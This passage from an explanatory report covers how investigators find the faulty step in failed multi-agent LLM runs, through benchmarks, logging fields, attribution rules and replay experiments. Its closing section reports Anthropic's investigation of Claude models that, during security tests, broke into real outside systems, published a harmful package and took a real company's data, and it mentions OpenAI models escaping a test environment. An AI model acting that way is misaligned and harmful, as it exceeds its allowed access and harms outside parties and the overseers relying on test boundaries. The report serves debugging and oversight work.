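Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It doesn't need access to the model that produced the output, because a different open model can process the recorded text with about the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues showed this with four small open models, not with large commercial ones. Sightline does need the exact input of the call. Developers who keep full inputs can therefore estimate these links years later, but logs of only outputs and tool calls may not be enough for a reliable estimate.

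## TraceElephant: which recorded fields help find the faulty step

Besides tracing where a value came from, an investigator has to identify which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this second task failure attribution. They usually study it by having a language model read the log of a failed run and comparing its answer with one that experts chose. They can also remove fields from the log and measure how much worse the answers become, which helps establish how detailed a record must be.

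### Who&When: logs of outputs only

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions that require web searches, files and calculations. In 126, software assembled a team for each question. The other 58 come mostly from Magentic-One, a system whose developers chose the agents and their roles by hand. The logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the input it was responding to.

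Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model read a log:

- *All at once*: the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model sees one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the error.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The best results were 53.5% for naming the faulty agent and 14.2% for naming the faulty step. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer to choose from. The hand-built runs involve 5.7 agents on average, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), but their logs have about 52 steps. In that paper's tests on these runs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%, so it must often have blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

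In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 184 failures and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them (about 39) without the missing inputs. The payment run would have the same problem, since outputs alone don't show what the checking agent received. But if the other 79% are attributable, missing inputs cannot be the main reason the first methods found only one faulty step in seven.

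### What TraceElephant records

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, to find out how much the missing fields matter. They collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed. Of the failed runs, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, 91 from Magentic-One, and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the researchers treated functions such as planning and tool use as separate components that could be at fault.

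They placed a small program between the agents and the language model, which saved every request and reply without any change to the agents' own code. The resulting record has three parts:

- *Metadata* for the whole run: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code.
- *Inputs* for each step: the complete text that the agent received.
- *Outputs* for each step: the agent's reply and, if it used a tool, the tool's name, arguments, result and status.

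This is a full-input record. Chen and colleagues also supply each system in a form others can rerun, so the record has some features of a replayable one.

Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The step score is below 0.667, the level under which Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, but the final labels could still be wrong. When a model names a different step from the label, its answer may match the one an expert gave before the discussion.

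### What happens when fields are missing

Chen and colleagues removed the metadata, the inputs, or both, and had GPT-4o find the error. In the all-at-once method, GPT-4o read everything in one go. In the agentic method, it could look through the outputs and open the full record of any step.

| What the model could read | All at once: agent | All at once: step | Agentic: agent | Agentic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
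| Full record | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The bottom row is close to a call record because it includes the outputs and tool calls, so the difference between the top and bottom rows roughly measures what a full-input record adds.

Chen and colleagues report that full records improve step accuracy by 76%. This is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%, or about 29 more correct answers among the 220 runs. Even with full records, the model missed the decisive step, which the experts had named as the origin of the failure, in about 70% of runs.

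The inputs and metadata seem to be more useful together. The agentic method gains 2 points over outputs alone when it also has the metadata, 6 when it has the inputs, and 13 when it has both. This may be because a reader needs to know both what an agent knew, which the inputs show, and what its job was, which the metadata shows, to judge whether it did that job badly. The 2-point gain is only about four runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

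For these results, the model also had the correct answer to each question or, for the software repairs, the test results. Without them, the agentic method's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. An investigator of the wrong payment would have similar information, because the supplier's real account number is known.

Most of Magentic-One's decisive steps came early in a run, where they were hardest to find. The model found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of a run, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 8% when it was in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often looks reasonable until later steps fail.

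The ability to rerun the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the faulty step was correctly identified in about six more runs. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The model first proposed up to three suspect steps from the log. The software then replayed the run up to each suspect step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked the next three steps. Because the replay did not continue to the end of the task, it tested whether the agent's behaviour improved but not whether the failure would have been avoided.

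### Two rules, two culprits

All these accuracies depend on the rule that the experts used to choose the decisive step, and the two benchmarks use different rules.

Who&When looks for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the rule formally. Keep everything before step *t* as it was, replace the action at *t* with a correct one, and let the run continue. If the task now succeeds, *t* is a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the answer:

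t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t leads to success

TraceElephant looks for the point where the run could no longer recover:

t* = the smallest t after which every feasible continuation fails

Chen and colleagues explain that an early mistake is not decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, they blame the verifier.

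The payment run has six main steps: the register lookup (1), the email (2), the compaction that drops the word "unverified" (3), the payment request (4), the checking agent's approval (5) and the transfer (6).

Suppose the checking agent's job includes catching suspicious changes to bank details, and it would have refused the payment if it had seen the label. Under the Who&When rule, the decisive step is 3, because steps 1 and 2 contain no mistake and a summary that kept the label would have led to a refusal. Under TraceElephant's rule, the decisive step is 5, because the checking agent could still have stopped the payment by asking where the new account number came from. A developer would therefore look at the compaction prompt under the first rule and the checking agent under the second. Both steps pass the but-for test, and more logging would not settle which one is to blame.

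The record affects how each rule applies. If the checking agent was instructed only to confirm the amount, it had no duty to question the account, and under TraceElephant's rule it would no longer be at fault for missing the change. An investigator needs the metadata to find out what the agent's instructions were. The inputs show that the checking agent never received the label. Many people would excuse it for that reason, but the rule doesn't specify whether an agent can be responsible for catching a mistake it had little chance of noticing from its input.

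Both rules are hard to apply when agents' decisions vary by chance. Suppose, as before, that the checking agent approves 90% of such requests without the label and 20% with it. Correcting step 3 would then prevent the payment in only 80% of reruns, and the Who&When rule doesn't specify how many successes are enough. Under TraceElephant's formula, step 3 wouldn't be decisive, because the checking agent would sometimes refuse even without the label, so failure wasn't yet inevitable. Step 5 wouldn't be decisive either if the payment agent occasionally stopped before sending approved money. Taken literally, the formula would move the blame towards the last step of almost every run. The annotators evidently didn't take it literally, because they placed so many decisive steps early.

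The Who&When rule also inherits the but-for test's trouble with two approvers: where either approval is enough, neither can be decisive.

People rarely carry out the correction that the rule describes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers define causes by what would happen after a change, but often identify them by reading the transcript. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by planting one error into each run that had been going well, which produced 12,326 failures with a known origin. This makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't settle whether a later checker should have caught the planted error.

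### How much experts disagree

Experts can disagree even when they follow the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about the right way to do the task. In one example, an agent decides to write code. One analyst accepts the decision, but another considers it a mistake because they expect the agent to search the web first.

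In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, and that requiring a single answer lowered their scores. Their evidence supports this only in part. They scored models on how closely a ranked list of suspect steps matched the experts' list, which is easier than naming one step. On the longer, hand-built runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, and a random ranking scored 0.13. The model did much better than chance, but its score is low enough that it could be making many errors as well as disagreeing reasonably with the experts.

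A model can also lose points because of how steps are numbered. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found a large gap between exact accuracy and accuracy within one step. The paper suggests that some models choose the tool result where an error became visible, while the labelled step is the decision that led to it. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in at most 29.1% of Who&When's hand-built runs, but came within five steps in up to 53.4%. An answer that close would help a developer who has 50 steps to read, but it is less useful for assigning blame, because a step five places away may belong to a different agent.

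An investigator can name more than one step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a dataset called Failure as a Process that separately marks the decisive error, the point after which runs did not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. An incident report on the payment could likewise list the faulty summary and the missed check as separate findings. This seems better than a single label, since the company probably needs to fix both.

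### Accuracy in late 2026

Methods that only read logs have improved a great deal since 2025. Three recent ones use Who&When's original logs, so they have no more information about each run than the first methods did.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model to score each step using the steps around it and the same agent's other actions. It found the faulty step in 63.3% of test runs from TracerTraj, the dataset it was trained on, but in only 20.1% of those from Who&When. It was more useful for giving a large model a list of steps likely to be faulty.

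*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and has a language model trace back through the information that each step reused. The model marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidates for the faulty step. The model then judges, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each candidate would have made the run succeed.

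*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), the newest of the three, uses simple rules to select steps connected to the final answer by a handoff of work between agents or by a shared number or identifier. A language model then reads those steps in detail, together with a short overview of the whole run.

The table shows how often each language model found the exact faulty step when reading the whole log at once and when working with the method. The EMFA figures combine separately published results for the two groups of runs.

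| Method | Language model | Reading all at once | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCon, August | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.3% | 43.5% |
| ASCon, August | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 22.8% | 36.4% |
| EMFA, October | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 44.6% |
| CoLFA, November | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.4% | 44.6% |
| CoLFA, November | GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA, November | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3% | 46.2% |

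The best methods now find a little under half of the decisive steps, about three times as many as in 2025. The rows are not strictly comparable, because CoLFA's readers received the correct answer to each question and EMFA's did not.

The logs did not change, so all of this gain comes from reading them better. Newer models account for some of it, but the methods matter more. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading each log all at once, did much worse than GPT-4o with EMFA and found the right step in only 2 of the 58 hand-built runs. Liao and colleagues also tried EMFA with three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7. All three did worse than GPT-4o, perhaps because the team developed EMFA with GPT-4o.

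Part of the improvement may come from teaching models the benchmark's labeling rule. Luo and colleagues also tested A2P, an earlier prompt that has the model propose a correction and predict what would follow. This procedure is close to the definition of a decisive error. A2P alone raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 28.3% to 43.5%, and CoLFA added less than 3 points to that. A model that has learned the Who&When rule might do worse on labels that follow TraceElephant's rule.

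The faulty step is still hard to find in long runs. On LongRCA Bench, whose runs average 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in 21.8% of cases with DeepSeek and 23.6% with GLM. When Luo and colleagues used the same prompt but gave the models every step in full, accuracy fell to 17.9% and 19.3%. More text can therefore lower a model's accuracy, even though TraceElephant's extra fields raised GPT-4o's. A developer can act on both results by storing the full inputs and having the model open only the ones it needs.

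### Do current models still need the missing fields?

A low score alone can't show whether the record or the reader is at fault, because "a thin record and a weak method produce the same number" (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CatchBench*). The comparison on Who&When kept the records the same and changed the readers. TraceElephant did the reverse, but its ablation relied mainly on GPT-4o, now an old model.

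In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed fields from the records of 216 constructed failures and tested five frontier models. In each failure, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and the later software followed it correctly. The same thing would happen if the payment agent picked the wrong supplier's identifier and the payment tool then correctly looked up that supplier's account.

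With the full record, the five models found the faulty step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. The models still recognised almost every failure, but none found the faulty step more than 0.5% of the time. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decisions (which reference the component had chosen), none of the models found the faulty step in any case.

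The zero is partly a result of the design. Zhu and Pu built the failures in pairs that differed only in where the wrong choice occurred, so without that field the two records in each pair were identical. The experiment therefore shows that no reader can make up for a missing decision in failures of this kind, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. The OpenTelemetry version was also minimal, and a company could log more under the same standard.

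When two records are identical but the errors began at different steps, the only justified answer is that the record doesn't show where the error began. Zhu and Pu used these pairs for a further test, in which they told the five models to name a step only if the evidence pointed to that step alone. Three of the models then gave fewer unsupported answers, but the other two still named a step every time.

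## Replaying a run with one step changed

To find out whether the wrong payment would have gone through if the summary had kept the word "unverified", an investigator has to put the word back and run the agents again:

1. Restore everything as it stood when the compaction finished, including the conversation, the memory notes and the data behind the tools.
2. Replace the summary with one that differs only in keeping the word "unverified".
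3. Let the agents carry on without further interference, using a fake payment tool.
4. Note whether the money goes to the wrong account.
5. Repeat this many times, and just as many times with the original summary.

Researchers often skip the reruns with the original summary, but without them the other results are hard to interpret.

### Comparing failure rates

Suppose the payment goes wrong in 80% of reruns when nobody changes anything. One rerun then has a one in five chance of producing a correct payment even if the edit did nothing. With three reruns, the chance of at least one correct payment is 49%. An investigator who tries three useless edits at each of ten steps is almost certain to find one that seems to work.

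Real agents can be this unstable. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs by teams of web-browsing agents three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. They also reran 536 failed runs up to three times each, and 6.9% of those runs succeeded at least once. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs in a simulated shop's back office from randomly chosen steps, again without changing anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The rate of chance recovery varies too much between systems for an investigator to rely on a figure measured on a different system.

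The effect of an edit is the failure rate without it minus the failure rate with it. Suppose 16 of 20 reruns fail with the original summary and 8 of 20 fail with the edited one. The difference is 40 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) = 0.40 ± 0.28

or 12 to 68 points. The missing word evidently mattered, but its effect could have been modest or very large. With only five reruns of each kind, the same two rates would give an interval from −15 to 95 points, which includes no effect at all.

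Smaller effects need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, using the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

reruns with the edit and another 290 without it. That is 580 reruns to test one suspected step. They also have to continue until the outcome is known, whereas TraceElephant's replays stopped after three steps.

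### DoVer: testing a suspicion

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *DoVer*, a system that finds a suspicious step in a log and then tests the suspicion by replay. It works on teams of agents led by an orchestrator, an agent that makes the plan and gives the others instructions. A language model divides the log into trials, each running from one plan to the next. For each trial, it selects a suspicious step and writes a correction to either the plan or an instruction. DoVer then loads the state saved just before that step, inserts the correction and runs the team three times.

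A suspicion counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two reruns but make little further progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the correction.

| Tasks | Trials tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
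| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The few trials missing from these rows were partly confirmed, meaning the team got closer to an answer without reaching it. In a separate test on school mathematics with a different team of agents, 49% of reruns succeeded.

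In a task about a Florida train timetable, the model reading the log attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing, so the replay refuted that explanation. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

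DoVer's confirmations are less convincing because it never reran the trials without the correction. If these teams recovered by chance as often as the agents in the simulated back office, about 19% of useless corrections would pass the two-out-of-three test, which is more than the share DoVer confirmed in either of the harder sets. These teams may recover by chance much less often, but nobody measured the rate.

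### CausalFlow: correcting every step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step except the last, instead of starting from a suspected step. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as "causally responsible" if any of them turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired |
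|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 330 | 52.4% |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% |
| Hard web searches | 146 | 21.9% |
| Medical web searches | 335 | 44.5% |

CausalFlow only predicted that many of these repairs would work. It ran the corrected Python programs, but for both kinds of web search it had a language model judge whether the corrected run would have succeeded. (The paper's main text says a language model also judged the arithmetic repairs, but its appendix says CausalFlow ran them.) People checked 30 repairs for each kind of web search and accepted 90.9% of those for hard searches and 86.2% of those for medical ones.

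The model writing the corrections could also see the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on hard web searches fell by 21 percentage points. The main result for those searches was a repair rate of only 21.9%, so most of those repairs may have depended on the answer.

A step can also pass the test by chance, because one success out of three is enough and CausalFlow doesn't rerun the original step. A fairer test would compare changing the step with simply trying again the same number of times. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) makes this comparison for models that repair their own code. On one benchmark, showing the model a trace of its failing program repaired 26.7% of the remaining failures, and writing a fresh program repaired 22.4%. On another, writing a fresh program did better, repairing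 6.5% compared with 4.9% for showing the trace.

CausalFlow also shows that keeping detailed records can make an agent worse at its job. It requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps with stated dependencies. On arithmetic problems, agents that did this got 75.0% right before any repair, while a model that wrote freely got 88.1%. A developer can avoid this loss by having separate software record the agent's calls, as Luan and colleagues do, but that record will not divide the model's reasoning into steps.

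### Drawing a step again

An investigator can also test a step without proposing a correction, by having the same model take the step again and seeing how the outcomes change. The system in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) repeats the step many times, continues each run to the end, and reports how much the rate of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to a different model.

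Drawing an early step again also makes the agent take every later step again, so a step that did nothing can appear important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example with four steps. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing, step 2 retrieves one of two documents at random, and step 4 follows the retrieved document 90% of the time. The outcome depends equally on steps 2 and 4, and it was 1 in a run where both took the value 1. Drawing step 2 again lowers the average outcome to 0.5, but so does drawing step 1 again, because step 2 is then drawn again too.

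Reruns that keep the original action solve this. Keeping step 1 and changing only the later steps still gives an average of 0.5, so step 1 has no effect. Keeping step 2 gives an average of 0.95, compared with 0.5 when it is drawn again. Canale and Soulis call these reruns a placebo and subtract their success rate from every score. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise compares the original action with four alternatives, rerunning each of the five at least three times.

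Shah instead handles the problem by naming the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. In all 60 simulated runs of the four-step example, this rule identified step 4. Mahale's measure, which reuses the original run's random numbers for the later steps, identified step 2 in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's measure finds whose choice made the difference. Who&When and TraceElephant disagree about the payment run for much the same reason.

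*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that sampling a step again reveals nothing about its effect if the model always makes the same choice. If the checking agent approves every time, the measured effect of its approval is zero, no matter how much the payment depended on it. The investigator would have to force a refusal to measure that effect.

Shah also handles steps that act together, using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result. It averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being kept or drawn again. Suppose the payment tool runs only if both checking agents approve, both approved in the original run, and each approves in 30% of new draws.

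- If B's approval stays fixed, drawing A's again lowers the chance of payment from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points.
- If B's approval is drawn again too, keeping A's approval gives a 30% chance and drawing it again gives 9%, a difference of 21 points.

A and B each get the average, 45.5 points, and together their shares make up the whole 91-point fall from 100% to 9%. Testing each approval separately would have given each 70 points. In Shah's simulation of a similar failure, the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45.

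The method also helps when either approval alone is enough. With the same 30% approval rate, the Shapley value gives each agent 24.5 points instead of zero. But Shah has validated the system only on small artificial models with known answers, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

### A repair may not reveal the cause

Changing a step can have a large, well-measured effect even if that step wasn't at fault. Suppose the investigator replaces the final transfer with a request for a person to confirm the account. This would stop nearly every wrong payment, but the transfer only carried out an approved request, and the word "unverified" had disappeared three steps earlier. The result shows that the wrong payment could still have been prevented at the final step.

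Several edits will often fix the same failed run. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent failed because its final email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure rewrote the email at step 43 of 44, and the run then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five without the edit. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five attempts, compared with none. One model changed a refund just before the email and made things worse. Canale and Soulis state that their score rewards an effective intervention, which need not target the earliest cause.

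Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in ordinary conversations in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 237 conversations in which a model did worse because it received its instructions in pieces, and replaced its earlier replies, one at a time, with "Acknowledged." In 151 conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, and in 100 of those, more than one did. Some of these improvements were luck. When they compared 219 replacements with fresh reruns of the unedited conversation, 57 did better, 35 did worse and the rest made no difference.

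An edit can also work by supplying information that the agent never had. If the investigator inserts the instruction "pay the account in the register", the agent will probably comply, but the investigator learns nothing about the summary. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one replacement action and removing free-text comments from it, so that the diagnosing model can't pass hints to the agent. For the payment run, the edit should add only the word "unverified" to the summary. The investigator could also delete that word from a similar run that ended well and see whether failures become more common.

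Someone still has to read the reruns, because a rerun can reach the right result for the wrong reason. Luan and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The team did not get the data from the web pages it opened. In one rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30% but said it had relied on general weather patterns. Similarly, a checking agent might refuse the payment because it misread the amount, and the rerun would still count as a success for the restored label.

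If correcting a step doesn't prevent the loss, that doesn't rule the step out as a cause either. The agents may have ignored the correction, or another fault may have been enough to cause the loss on its own.

### What the record must contain

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input of each model call | The checking agent may see a warning in the rerun that it never received in the original |
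| The model version, its sampling settings and the software that served it | The failure rates may describe a different model |
| The agents' code, prompts and tool descriptions | The rerun tests a pipeline that someone has since changed |
| Every model output and tool result before the edit, in order | The agents may take another path and never reach the suspected step |
| Memory notes and files | The agent lacks facts from earlier sessions, such as a supplier's previous change of bank |
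| The outside data that tools can read, and when they read it | The agents see today's mailbox and register, perhaps with the fraudulent email deleted |
| Which tools have lasting effects | The rerun may send the money again |

Luan and colleagues' system uses such a record to replay a run. It restarts the agents' original code and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If a call matches the recorded one, the system returns the recorded result. When it reaches the step under test, it makes the edit and lets the real models and tools take over. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when starting again from scratch. Some of the remaining attempts didn't reproduce the failure because outside services responded differently. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one with an error.

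Few existing logs contain enough detail to replay a run with one step changed. Ma and colleagues could not use the published logs from Who&When, which contain only the agents' messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step. Adding checkpoints to the two agent systems took considerable engineering work. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury say in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that current testing frameworks also give limited support for recording or replaying the random parts of a run.

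A retired model is a harder problem than a missing file. The recorded outputs can still bring the run to the suspected step, but no one can then generate what the original model would have done next. Continuing the run with a newer model would show only how the newer model behaves. In Kwon's budget test, a warning label nearly eliminated one model's errors and made no difference to another's, so switching models could reverse the finding. A company that uses a hosted model should therefore run its replays soon after an incident and keep the results. If the model is open-weight, the company can archive the model itself.

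Tools that change the outside world are hard to replay after the edited step. Up to that step, the software can return the recorded result of every call. After it, the agents may make calls they never made in the original run, such as asking the bank to check the payee's name, and the record contains no results for those calls. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem because their whole shop is a small simulation that they can restore exactly. To do the same, a company would need working copies of its mailbox, register and bank connection. Mahale proposes that developers label each tool's effects in advance as harmless, reversible or unsafe. Replay software would refuse to run the unsafe tools and record each refusal, so that readers know which reruns are missing from the results.

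### Making models repeatable

Replay is harder because a model can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, where it chooses the most probable token every time. Li and colleagues reran 60 of their most influential edits twice more at that setting, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

Mahale describes an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab that identified the main reason. They sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change the most probable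 token. When the team used batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

This repeatability holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. A customer of a hosted model usually controls neither, but Shah found that runs replayed exactly on a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

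Repeatable inference lets an investigator reproduce the original run and rule out the server as the reason for a difference between runs. The investigator still needs many reruns, because an edited summary is a new input and a single reply to it shows only what happens with one set of random numbers. At temperature zero, the reply may also depend on incidental wording, so the investigator would want to try several versions of the edit.

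If this run is replayed with one step changed and the same random numbers, the result depends partly on how the software uses those numbers, which has little to do with why the checking agent approved. Software typically picks a token by laying the tokens' probabilities end to end and finding where a random number falls. A small change in those probabilities moves all the boundaries, so the same number can select an unrelated token. In Mahale's simulations with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two slightly different sets of probabilities led to the same token as rarely as 0.4% of the time. A method that matches the choices as closely as possible reached 82%, but it needs the original probabilities for every token, the most burdensome item to record on Mahale's list.

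### Choosing steps without rerunning them

Testing every step of a long run takes a lot of computation. For a 60-step run, 20 reruns per step with an edit and 20 without add up to 2,400 partial runs. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which steps would matter. They first removed events from recorded runs one at a time and replayed the rest to measure the effect, then trained a small model to predict those effects from 13 features of the log, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages and whether later steps retrieve it from memory.

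On kinds of runs absent from its training data, the model's top five picks included 93% of the events that replay ranked highest. A simpler version found 73% and random picks found 45%, so the task was easier than the 93% suggests. The predictions take milliseconds and involve no reruns, although training the model did involve them.

Such a prediction can't establish a cause in a new incident, because it only estimates what a replay would show. It also misses whatever removing one event at a time would miss. Cha and colleagues present it as a way to choose which steps to replay when the number of replays is limited, which seems the right use. An investigator could test the five highest-ranked steps with enough reruns instead of testing all 60 with too few.

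### Down to single sentences

Replaying a whole step can show that the checking agent nearly withheld approval, but not what led it to approve. If the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, an investigator can intervene within the step.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. At every sentence, they cut the text off and had the model continue 100 times. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers reached with the sentence to those reached when the model wrote something different in its place. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, since those hardly changed anything.

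In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Its chance of finishing with the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. A simpler test, in which the model has to stop at each sentence and answer immediately, didn't show the rise because the model had not yet done the calculation.

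Across the 20 solutions, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea mattered more than sentences in which it calculated something. The calculations were often necessary, but an earlier plan had already made them likely. In the payment run, the sentence with the account number might matter less than an earlier one such as "The summary is more recent than the register, so I will rely on it." Replaying the whole model call would treat both sentences as one step. Resampling also tests the reasoning text, which is otherwise only the agent's own account of its decision. If the model makes the same payment whatever it writes in place of the sentence about the summary, that sentence probably did not drive the decision. Anthropic has used resampling in an investigation of four cyber incidents.

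This level of detail takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Continuing 100 times from every sentence of an average solution takes 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each covers half of the text on average. Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the answer became settled, which reduces the total somewhat. For an agent, each continuation might also have to include all the later steps and tool calls. Even with 100 continuations per sentence, the difference between two failure rates can have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way, and a single sentence may well have a smaller effect than that.

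It therefore makes sense to find the important step first and resample sentences only within it. The results so far come from a small set of mathematics problems, and Bogdan and colleagues say their methods don't yet fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the answer. An investigator also needs the full reasoning text and a model that can continue from the middle of it. Providers hide the reasoning of many commercial models, so even a complete record of what the agent's developer received may not allow a sentence-by-sentence replay.

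## Anthropic's investigation of four cyber incidents: an explanation revised

In 2026, Anthropic investigated how several of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had better evidence than most investigators are likely to have. The transcripts were complete and included the models' reasoning text, and Anthropic could rerun the models and examine their internal activity. Even so, it withdrew its first explanation within six weeks.

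The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the machines connected.

Anthropic began checking its transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth in September.

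| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system after its practice target shut down | Part of a simulated copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
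| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Machines set up for the exercise |

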